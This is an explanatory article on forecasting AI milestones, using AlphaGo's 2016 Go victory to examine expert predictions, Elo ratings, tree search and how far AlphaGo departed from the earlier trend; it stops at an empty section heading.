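# Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone: the 2016 Go result, why experts misjudged its date, and whether estimates of cognitive work would help

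## What happened in Go in 2015 and 2016, and what is a milestone forecast?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Many forecasts concern a capability milestone, which is a stated task with a standard of performance that a system either has or has not met. One example is beating a top professional at the board game Go in an even match. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, met that standard in March 2016, when it beat the South Korean player Lee Sedol by four games to one. Some experts had expected this to take about ten years longer.

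### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more territory at the end wins. White receives bonus points for moving second, usually including a half point to make draws rare.

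In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue worked by looking ahead. A program of this kind builds a tree of possible continuations from its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards from those scores to choose a move, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

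The tree of possible moves in Go grows far too quickly to search this way. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) that a player has about 35 possible moves a turn in chess and 250 in Go. With typical game lengths of 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, that makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. Nobody searches the whole tree, so a short search gives a better comparison. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed, without shortcuts, examining every line six moves deep would take about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go.

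Judging a position is also harder in Go than in chess. In chess, counting each side's pieces gives a good rough estimate of who is ahead. In Go, a player who is behind in territory often has the better strategic position, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey by several builders of Go programs, reported that the best evaluation functions then known judged positions no better than a beginner.

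Go players express strength in ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, rise to 1 kyu, and then go from 1 dan up to 7 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone placed on the board before play starts, so a 3 dan amateur who gives a 1 dan amateur two stones should win about half the time. An even game has no handicap. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. The whole professional scale usually spans no more than two or three stones. Because 9 dan is the highest rank, it includes both ordinary senior professionals and the best players in the world.

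### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's two networks

Monte Carlo tree search, which came into computer Go in 2006, gets by without an evaluation function. The program judges a position by playing it out to the end many times, with partly random moves, and counting the wins. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* divides the procedure into four phases, which the program repeats until its time for the move runs out:

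1. Descent: starting from the current position, the program follows the tree it has built so far, taking the highest-scoring move at each step, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Roll-out: from there it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Update: it adds the result to the running totals of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. Growth: it adds the first new position of the roll-out to the tree.

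The score in the first phase has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. A common rule adds a bonus for neglect to the observed success rate:

score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

N is the number of simulations that began with the move, W is how many of those were won, T is the total number of simulations from the position, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. Suppose C is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 simulations, and move B has won only 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A. The tree therefore grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere.

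The method raised the best programs from about 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server, to 4 dan amateur by the time of the 2012 survey. That was still well short of professional strength on the full board.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and guided it with two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts. The policy network proposes moves for a given position, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so legal ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can judge a line of play without following it to the end of the game.

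DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from about 160,000 human games, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, against an earlier record of 44% (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). Imitation alone would not make the network better than the players it copied, so it then played thousands of games against versions of itself. DeepMind used these games for reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens the choices that lead to wins. After this second stage, the policy network could beat the strongest earlier programs without any search. DeepMind then used positions from self-play to train the value network.

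AlphaGo's novelty is debatable. Koch found no genuinely novel insight in the algorithms, only established techniques and superb engineering. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written shortly before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage called the program's combination of neural networks and tree search novel, but noted that other teams were already using neural networks in their Go programs.

### The matches

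AlphaGo first played a professional in private in London, on 5–9 October 2015. Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, lost all five formal games but won two of five informal games with less thinking time. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the design.

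Koch placed Fan Hui outside the world's best 300 players. Lee Sedol was a 9 dan with 18 international titles. Based on the program's games against Fan Hui, Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. The program he played in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016 was much stronger than the version that had played Fan Hui in October. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

In May 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none. In October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It began with random play against itself. A single network both proposed moves and predicted the winner, and the search no longer used roll-outs. Each round of games improved the network, which made play in the next round stronger. After three days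 of training AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, and after 40 days it had surpassed Master.

### Ratings and computation

Ranks are too coarse for measuring progress, so researchers usually turn to Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, with a win counting as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the formula is:

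expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding odds as about 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists 0.76 and 0.92 because it uses a slightly different curve.

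After each game, each player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond to results. If K is 20, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 5 points for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from results. Four wins in five games imply a lead of about 240 points, though five games are too few for a firm estimate. A score of 100–0 shows that the gap is large, but not how large. A rating is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same list. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains that adding the same number to everybody's rating leaves every expected score unchanged. Two players rated 3,000 on different lists may therefore not be equally strong.

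Progress in AI also depends on computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a system. Inference compute is the computation the finished system uses to do a task, such as choosing a move.

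A hypothetical machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP in three days of training. If the trained program uses the same machine for two seconds a move over 150 moves, it performs 3 × 10^16 FLOP during the game, about a thousandth as much. More computation during either training or play can make a program stronger. AlphaGo Zero improved between its third and fortieth days of training, and a program that uses tree search generally plays better with more time or more processors for each move.

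### Rates and thresholds

A forecaster can try to predict how fast a system will improve, or the date on which it will reach a given level. "Go programs will gain 100 Elo points a year" is a forecast of a rate. "A program will beat a top professional in an even match by 2020" is a forecast of a threshold, and it is the kind that draws attention when it fails. A date of this sort contains a rate, whether or not the forecaster states one, along with an estimate of the distance still to go:

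wait = gap / rate

Suppose the best program is 600 points below the target and a forecaster expects progress of 100 points a year, which means a wait of six years. If the actual rate is 200 points a year, the milestone arrives after three years, three years early, and if it is 50, the milestone arrives after twelve years, six years late. Halving the rate doubles the wait for a fixed gap, so overestimating the rate by a factor of two causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same factor.

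In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of earlier years in computer Go and forecast superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Programs' ranks on the KGS Go server later rose more slowly. Brundage thought that anyone who had repeated the exercise about a year before AlphaGo's victory would probably have forecast a different date, although the milestone was the same.

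The forecast also depends on the unit used to measure progress. In the European Go Federation's rating table, a 4 dan amateur is rated 2,400 points, a 7 dan amateur or 1 dan professional 2,700, and a 9 dan professional 2,940. Suppose a forecaster saw programs climbing one amateur rank, or 100 points, a year. Going from 4 dan amateur to 9 dan professional would take eleven years if the forecaster counted the eleven ranks between them, but a little over five if the forecaster counted the 540 points.

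The date depends on the exact threshold. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a 9 dan professional in an even game, but on a small 9 by 9 board. In 2008 the program MoGo had beaten an 8 dan professional on the full board with a nine-stone handicap. On the full board without a handicap, a program first beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the world's best in March 2016. For superhuman play, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017. She reasoned that AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May of that year did not prove it the better player overall. But a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 360 Elo points. It would be the favourite against Ke Jie even if the May version's chance of beating him in any one game was only a little over one in nine.

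## What had people predicted about computer Go before AlphaGo?

The idea that AlphaGo came ten years early goes back partly to DeepMind. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which announced the win over Fan Hui, said that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. It cited three articles: one by Jonathan Schaeffer on computers and games (2000), one by Martin Müller on computer Go (2002), and one in *Wired* (May 2014). The first two are older than Monte Carlo tree search. If Schaeffer and Müller put the win at least ten years off, they were right, since it came thirteen years after Müller's article. Only the *Wired* article could show that people still expected a long wait shortly before AlphaGo.

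Most forecasts about Go concerned the best human players, so it is natural to measure them against March 2016. If Grace's date of 2017 for superhuman play is used instead, the forecasts that were too late are off by about a year less.

### Forecasts that were too late

The *Wired* forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and whose program Crazy Stone was the strongest of its day. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) notes that Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a handicap of only four stones. According to *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* (Oremus, 2016), the program's creators gave it no chance against a human champion. When *Wired* asked them to speculate on when a program would win, they guessed ten years, and the magazine warned that this might be too optimistic. Ten years from May 2014 is May 2024,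 about eight years too late.

David Levy's forecast was further off. Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had worked on game-playing programs for most of his adult life. He had correctly predicted the year a computer would beat the world chess champion, and that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. From then on he repeatedly said that Go programs would take until about 2035 to reach world-champion level, as he wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* a month before the Lee Sedol match. That was 19 years too late. He explained that he had not accounted for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to take on Go.

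The longest forecast appeared two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of Go, said it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at the game. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. A foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, but the offer was due to expire in 2000, and Go programmers hoped it would be extended for another century or two. Hut described the programs of his day accurately, but he was not a specialist in computer Go, and his forecast is hard to fault because he hedged it with "may be".

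The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful forecast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That was about eight years too late, the same error as Coulom's guess. Some Go players had made similar estimates. When the program Zen reached 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011, one participant in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* called the progress stunning and put better-than-human play "maybe 10 years" away, which was about five years too late. But a player in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) recalled that a few years earlier many of them had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall.

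A show of hands in June 2012 is harder to score. The Association for Computing Machinery was celebrating the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth, and some 33 winners of its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, were due to attend. On one panel, Ken Thompson, a Turing Award winner and computer chess pioneer, was asked about Go and gave a pessimistic view. He recalled that at a computer chess championship around 1980, everybody except him had been far too optimistic about beating the world champion. The moderator then polled the audience on how long Go would take, starting at 90 years and coming down ten at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years. Only one person raised his hand for less than ten, and the others laughed.

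The poll covered everyone in the room, with no separate count for the Turing Award winners. The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years", which was right, and others to mean "about ten years", which was six years too late. Many never raised a hand, either because they thought it would take more than a century or because they didn't want to guess in public. The audience does seem to have been too pessimistic, but nobody can calculate an average date from the show of hands.

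### Forecasts that were close

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, got the date right and the method wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search that had worked in chess. His argument was mostly about hardware:

- One chip of a new design could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
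- Running 480 such chips in parallel would give at least another factor of 100.
- Ten years of Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, would give a third factor of 100.

Together these made a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, able to search more than 100 trillion positions a second. Hsu thought that better ways of cutting off useless branches would keep the search tree for Go about as manageable as the one for chess.

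AlphaGo reached the target in less than nine years, but by a different method. According to Silver and colleagues, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu's date therefore gives little support to his reasoning. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply from the time, considered Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction. That was a better guess about the method, since AlphaGo kept their tree search, but the reply gave no date.

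In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated that computers would reach superhuman play in 2015, which was a year too early. Michael Bowling, who had developed the program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, made a correct but less precise forecast. When Brundage asked him at a conference in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, he said five years at most.

Brundage also relayed Alex Champandard's account of a meeting of game-AI experts about a year before the Lee Sedol match. The experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress in Go. They gave no date, so their error in years can't be measured, but what they described did happen. Brundage estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, far more than had worked on earlier Go programs.

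In December 2014, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, announcing that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human Go players. It was about research by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, who had trained a network on human games. Without any search, the network beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games, but it won only 12% of its games against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search. A reader could have taken these results as a sign of what was coming, or seen the network as one more program that lost to existing ones.

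Go players also heard a rumour about DeepMind's own expectations. The online thread *Go and AI* began with news of an announcement that Go would be a solved problem, in AI terms, by about 2016. The poster attributed this to "Demis", presumably Hassabis, and took it to mean the level that Deep Blue had reached in chess. He added that the wording was his own and that the only clear prediction was of dramatic progress. The thread has no visible date, but its participants mention the poker result, which Oremus places in 2014. If the account is accurate, this was the best of the forecasts, and it came from the man in charge of the work it predicted.

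| When | Forecaster and background | Claim | Implied date | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1994 | David Levy, chess player and game-AI specialist | World-champion level in Go | About 2035 | 19 years late |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | Perhaps 100 years or more before a computer beats humans | 2097 or later | 81 years late or more |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, co-builder of Deep Blue | A champion-level machine is possible within 10 years, by brute force | By 2017 | None, but the wrong method |
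| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Superhuman play in 4 years if the trend continues | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2011 | A Go player on a forum | Better-than-human play in "maybe 10 years" | 2021 | 5 years late |
| June 2012 | Audience at the Turing centenary | Ten years or more, with one vote for less | 2022 or later, if "ten" meant "about ten" | 6 years late or more, on that reading |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom, maker of Crazy Stone | A win over a top player in 10 years | 2024 | 8 years late |
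| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | World champion beaten in about a decade if the trend continues | 2024 | 8 years late |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues, game-AI researchers | Programs will "eventually" match the best humans | None | No date to score |
| 2014 or later | Demis Hassabis, according to a forum post | Go solved "in AI terms" | About 2016 | None, if the post is accurate |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, game-AI researcher | Superhuman play within 5 years | By 2020 | None |

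### Between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches

After DeepMind announced in January 2016 that its program had beaten a professional, Fan Hui, forecasters had to judge whether it could beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, six weeks later. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Conn (2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*) that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan, but that he couldn't confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach. Neither gave a probability for the match.

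The evidence from October was mixed. In CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud reported that some experts thought Fan Hui had led for much of the October match and that a player like Lee would have won comfortably. DeepMind agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but said its current program was much stronger. No one outside DeepMind could test this before the match with Lee, so Cauwet and Teytaud said only that its optimism might prove justified. Brundage was more optimistic. On 8 March, the day before the first game, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance, partly because Hassabis seemed confident and had access to the test results. He also had a projection of how the program's strength grew with hardware.

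Forecasting websites collected probabilities from many users before the match. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February, after the Fan Hui announcement, and stood at 65% on 8 March. Metaculus, a similar site, had 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. In a later dispute about the forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating Lee. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually not specialists in the subject. On Metaculus, more than 80% of forecasters had put the chance above 20%.

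The jump from about 20% to about 90% probably comes from another question. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) asked about any professional, and it opened on 22 December 2015, when the Fan Hui match was over but still secret. When it closed on 1 March, the combined forecast of 131 people was 90%. That forecast must have been much lower at first, because the crowd's baseline score was −4.4 even though the event happened, and a steady forecast of 50% would have scored zero. The score fits a start near 20% but doesn't prove one. The obvious reason for the rise is the January announcement of the Fan Hui result, since the Lee match had not yet begun.

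The question covered only 2016, so a starting forecast of 20%, if the crowd did start there, would not mean that it expected a ten-year wait. Someone who thought the milestone would probably come in 2018 could reasonably have given it a 20% chance of coming in 2016.

Crowd forecasts for the Lee match shifted later, as the games were played. Good Judgment Open put the chance of an AlphaGo win at 98% when its question closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won the first two games. Metaculus then asked whether Lee would win any of the remaining three. The 73 forecasters who answered put the chance at 25%, though their estimates varied widely, and Lee went on to win the fourth game.

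Yudkowsky responded that he had meant superforecasters specifically, not everyone on the two sites. His claim that they gave AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee could still be true, because neither site's overall figure separates them from other users. But the claim is wrong about forecasters in general.

### Did experts as a group expect another decade?

Brundage objected to this claim before the Lee match began. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go, and he argued that the talk of a long wait rested on cherry-picked, unscientific polls. He and others had said publicly, well before the Fan Hui announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic.

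The way Coulom's guess spread supports him. A Big Think summary of the *Wired* article presented one team's speculative estimate as a prediction by "experts" that computer dominance was "at least" ten years away, which also turned the estimate into a minimum. Silver and colleagues then cited the same *Wired* article for their own claim of "at least a decade".

DeepMind's other two citations don't make up for this. DeepMind cited Schaeffer and Müller, among others, for a wait of at least a decade, but the two had published a more recent view in a July 2014 article with Kishimoto. They ranked programs on the full board as strong amateurs and said that progress had slowed over the past few years. They believed that programs would eventually play as well as the best humans, but they didn't say when.

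There is better evidence that many researchers were surprised. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go within the next decade. Cauwet and Teytaud wrote that the field had expected such progress about ten years later. None of them worked for DeepMind, but they all commented after the announcement, when the ten-year figure was already circulating, and none cited a survey. Conn wrote that "most" AI researchers had expected it to take close to a decade, but gave no count either.

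Brundage's counterexamples have the same weakness, because he published Bowling's answer and Champandard's account only after the Fan Hui result was known, and he chose them to make a point. One of his arguments also fails. He doubted that anyone extrapolating the trend in recent years would have arrived at ten years or more, though he said he had not looked closely. Bostrom had done almost exactly that in 2014 and got "about a decade".

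Only a few forecasts survive, those that somebody happened to write down or remember. Most of those that named a date, rather than a limit, were too late, including forecasts by several people who knew the subject well. We can't tell from them what share of experts expected a long wait, or what the typical expert would have said. Specialists also disagreed. Yamashita and Coulom both wrote Go programs, but their predicted dates were nine years apart, and the later forecast was for the later date.

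Only the users of the forecasting sites attached probabilities to dates, so it is unclear how confident the other forecasters were. Suppose Coulom's estimate of ten years meant an even chance of a win by May 2024, and that the chance was the same in each year until a win happened. The probability of a win by March 2016, 22 months after he spoke, would then be 1 − 2^(−1.83/10), or about 12%. On that reading, AlphaGo's win was surprising but doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable.

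## How far did AlphaGo depart from the trend?

A forecaster who dates a milestone eight years too late may have misread the trend, or progress may have outpaced it. To find out which happened in Go, we can compare AlphaGo's strength in October 2015 with the strength that earlier progress implied for that date.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the word discontinuity for an abrupt advance far above the earlier trend, and measures its size in years. Its researchers explain the calculation in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They work out how many years the new progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtract the years that actually passed:

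size = (progress since the last data point / earlier rate) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same calculation, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the missing progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

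The size of AlphaGo's departure from the trend depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. The researchers choose which stretch of history to use and, as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges, rely on judgment to extrapolate it. A jump measured in years may also change size if the forecaster measures performance in a different unit. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for decades. Princeton CITP's blog had presented this as slower than exponential progress, but its *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports some readers' objection that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality.

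AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The completed case studies include chess but not Go. In a passage quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had called Go a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. The size of AlphaGo's jump therefore has to be worked out from the records of Go programs.

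### Go programs before AlphaGo

The best collection of those records, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), predates AlphaGo by about two years. Grace found that Go programs had improved for three decades by about one stone, or one amateur rank, a year.

For the 1990s, her evidence came partly from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. The winning program played young teenagers of about 6 dan amateur strength, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. Programs gained slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time it stayed the same for three years. Handicaps changed in steps of two stones, which probably made progress look more uneven than it was.

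The Go programmer David Fotland and contributors to a Go wiki estimated the other early figures. Fotland warned that these estimates were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The evidence improved once programs began playing people on the KGS server. Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Several programs improved at about the same rate on a list that counted only ranks held for at least 20 rated games in a row.

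These ranks reflect improvements in both software and hardware, since programmers could run their programs on any machine they liked. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for around half of the progress.

The trend then slowed. Programs reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011 and 6 dan in 2012, but Silver and colleagues still listed Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan in the AlphaGo paper, submitted in November 2015. At the old rate, the programs would have gained about three more ranks by then. Ranks are a coarse measure, so the programs may have improved somewhat within 6 dan.

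Progress picked up again when other teams adopted neural networks. Tian and Zhu, two researchers at Facebook, began developing a program called darkforest in May 2015. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), darkforest's policy network held a stable 3 dan on KGS without any search, and the full program held 5 dan. Tian and Zhu's own paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), reports that one version of the network won 47 of 57 games against 1 dan players and 18 of 29 against 3 dan players.

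Brundage noted that darkforest had improved by two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan. It was still catching up with older programs, but in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached the 7 dan range, a new high. This result suggests that neural networks would have restarted progress in computer Go even without DeepMind, though a gain of one rank in more than three years was still slower than the old trend.

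### AlphaGo's strength on different hardware

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength in an internal tournament, using an Elo scale anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. Crazy Stone scored 1,929 and Zen 1,888. The researchers also varied AlphaGo's hardware. The program ran its search and roll-outs on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and its neural networks on GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once.

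The table shows their ratings for versions that had two seconds a move. The last two columns give each version's lead over Crazy Stone and the number of years that lead represents at the old rate, which Grace put at one rank a year. The conversion from Elo points to ranks uses the researchers' estimate that one amateur dan on KGS is worth roughly 230 points.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
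|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 921 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 | 4.4 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 1,150 | 5.0 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 | 5.4 |

The first four versions ran on a single machine and the others on several machines together. The version with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui. Its rating implies an expected score of 79% against him, and it won eight of their ten games, counting the informal ones.

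The second GPU added 557 points, more than half of the difference between the weakest and strongest versions. Going from 2 GPUs to 280 added only 430. With a single GPU, the policy and value networks probably had to wait for each other, so that version would be an unusually poor guide to what the method could do on a small machine.

### Brundage's adjustment

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked like a bigger break from the trend than it was, because DeepMind had used more hardware, data and people than earlier teams. In his view, Crazy Stone was the best result for a small team with a modest computer, while AlphaGo on a large cluster was the best result for a large team with a huge one, so the two belong to different records.

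On hardware, he pointed out that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs, and he found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The figures support his claim about the one-GPU version. Its lead of 252 rating points over Crazy Stone is about one amateur rank, or an expected score of 81%, and Zen's later climb from 6 to 7 dan could have cancelled it. The comparison is rough because Crazy Stone had five seconds a move and the AlphaGo versions in the table had two, although DeepMind listed the same rating, 2,890, for the eight-GPU version at both speeds.

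But this argument rests almost entirely on the version with one GPU. A second GPU, still far from a large cluster, raises the lead to 809 points. The table also leaves out the computation used for training. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks before any of these games, so even the one-GPU version depended on a large amount of hardware.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. A version with neither neural network, running on the same 48 CPUs, was rated only 1,457, well below Crazy Stone, so the extra CPUs cannot explain AlphaGo's lead. With both networks and eight GPUs, it was rated 2,890. The GPUs were essential, but only because they ran the networks, so the gain cannot be cleanly divided between hardware and method.

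Data is a weaker explanation. Brundage thought the human games from KGS might have helped AlphaGo succeed, though he had not checked what data other programs used. But Clark and Storkey's network had also learned from human games without getting close to AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo Zero later did better than AlphaGo without any human games, so the method didn't need them, though they may have let DeepMind succeed sooner.

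AlphaGo's team was much larger than those behind earlier Go programs. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, which fits Brundage's estimate of the team's size. Grace found that individuals or pairs had written most of the earlier programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and that university groups had written others, such as Fuego and MoGo. Darkforest had one or two developers. A team around ten times as large should make faster progress, but nobody has measured how much faster in Go, so the extra effort can't be converted into years of progress.

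### The size of the jump

Without any adjustment, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was ahead of Crazy Stone by 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. The tournament used a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so less than a year had passed and the discontinuity was between four and five years, less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

Handicap games provide a check that depends less on Elo ratings. The eight-GPU AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games. Under DeepMind's rules, that handicap was worth about half a stone less than usual, but a 77% win rate adds nearly one rank. AlphaGo was therefore between four and five ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, close to the 4.2 in the table.

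If the comparison uses the one-GPU version, as Brundage suggested, the lead falls to 1.1 years. The discontinuity is a year or less after allowing for the time since Crazy Stone's 2015 release. But this comparison excludes AlphaGo's additional hardware while using a trend that includes decades of hardware improvements. If hardware produced half of the old trend, better software alone gained about 115 points a year. At that rate, the one-GPU version is 2.2 years ahead and the two-GPU version is 7.0 years ahead. The adjusted estimate runs from almost nothing to about seven years, depending mainly on whether one or two GPUs count as a fair match for Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs.

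The choice of trend has a similar effect. Suppose Crazy Stone was no stronger in 2015 than the 6 dan programs of 2012, so the last real progress came more than three years before AlphaGo. If the old rate still applied, some progress was overdue, and the discontinuity of the version that beat Fan Hui shrinks to about two years. But a forecaster in 2015 could have taken the slowdown as a sign that the rate had changed. If he had expected half the old rate, the same version would have been about ten years early, around AI Impacts' minimum.

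The Lee Sedol match came further ahead of the trend. Brundage put Lee's level at around 3,500, which is 1,571 points above Crazy Stone, or 6.8 years of progress at the old rate. A forecaster extending the trend in late 2015 would therefore have expected a win over Lee in 2022, about six years later than it happened. Rémi Coulom's guess of 2024 was close to that date, so most of his error came from AlphaGo's departure from the trend.

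Several gaps in the evidence make these estimates uncertain:

- Nobody published a test of Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Brundage thought darkforest the best comparison, since it ran on as many as 64 GPUs, but it used a different mix of processors and went offline after AlphaGo's victory.
- The largest AlphaGo versions won every game against other programs. Their ratings therefore depend mostly on games against smaller versions of AlphaGo, and such ratings can exaggerate differences in strength.
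- KGS ranks came from games on changing hardware, so they don't show how fast software alone was improving.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

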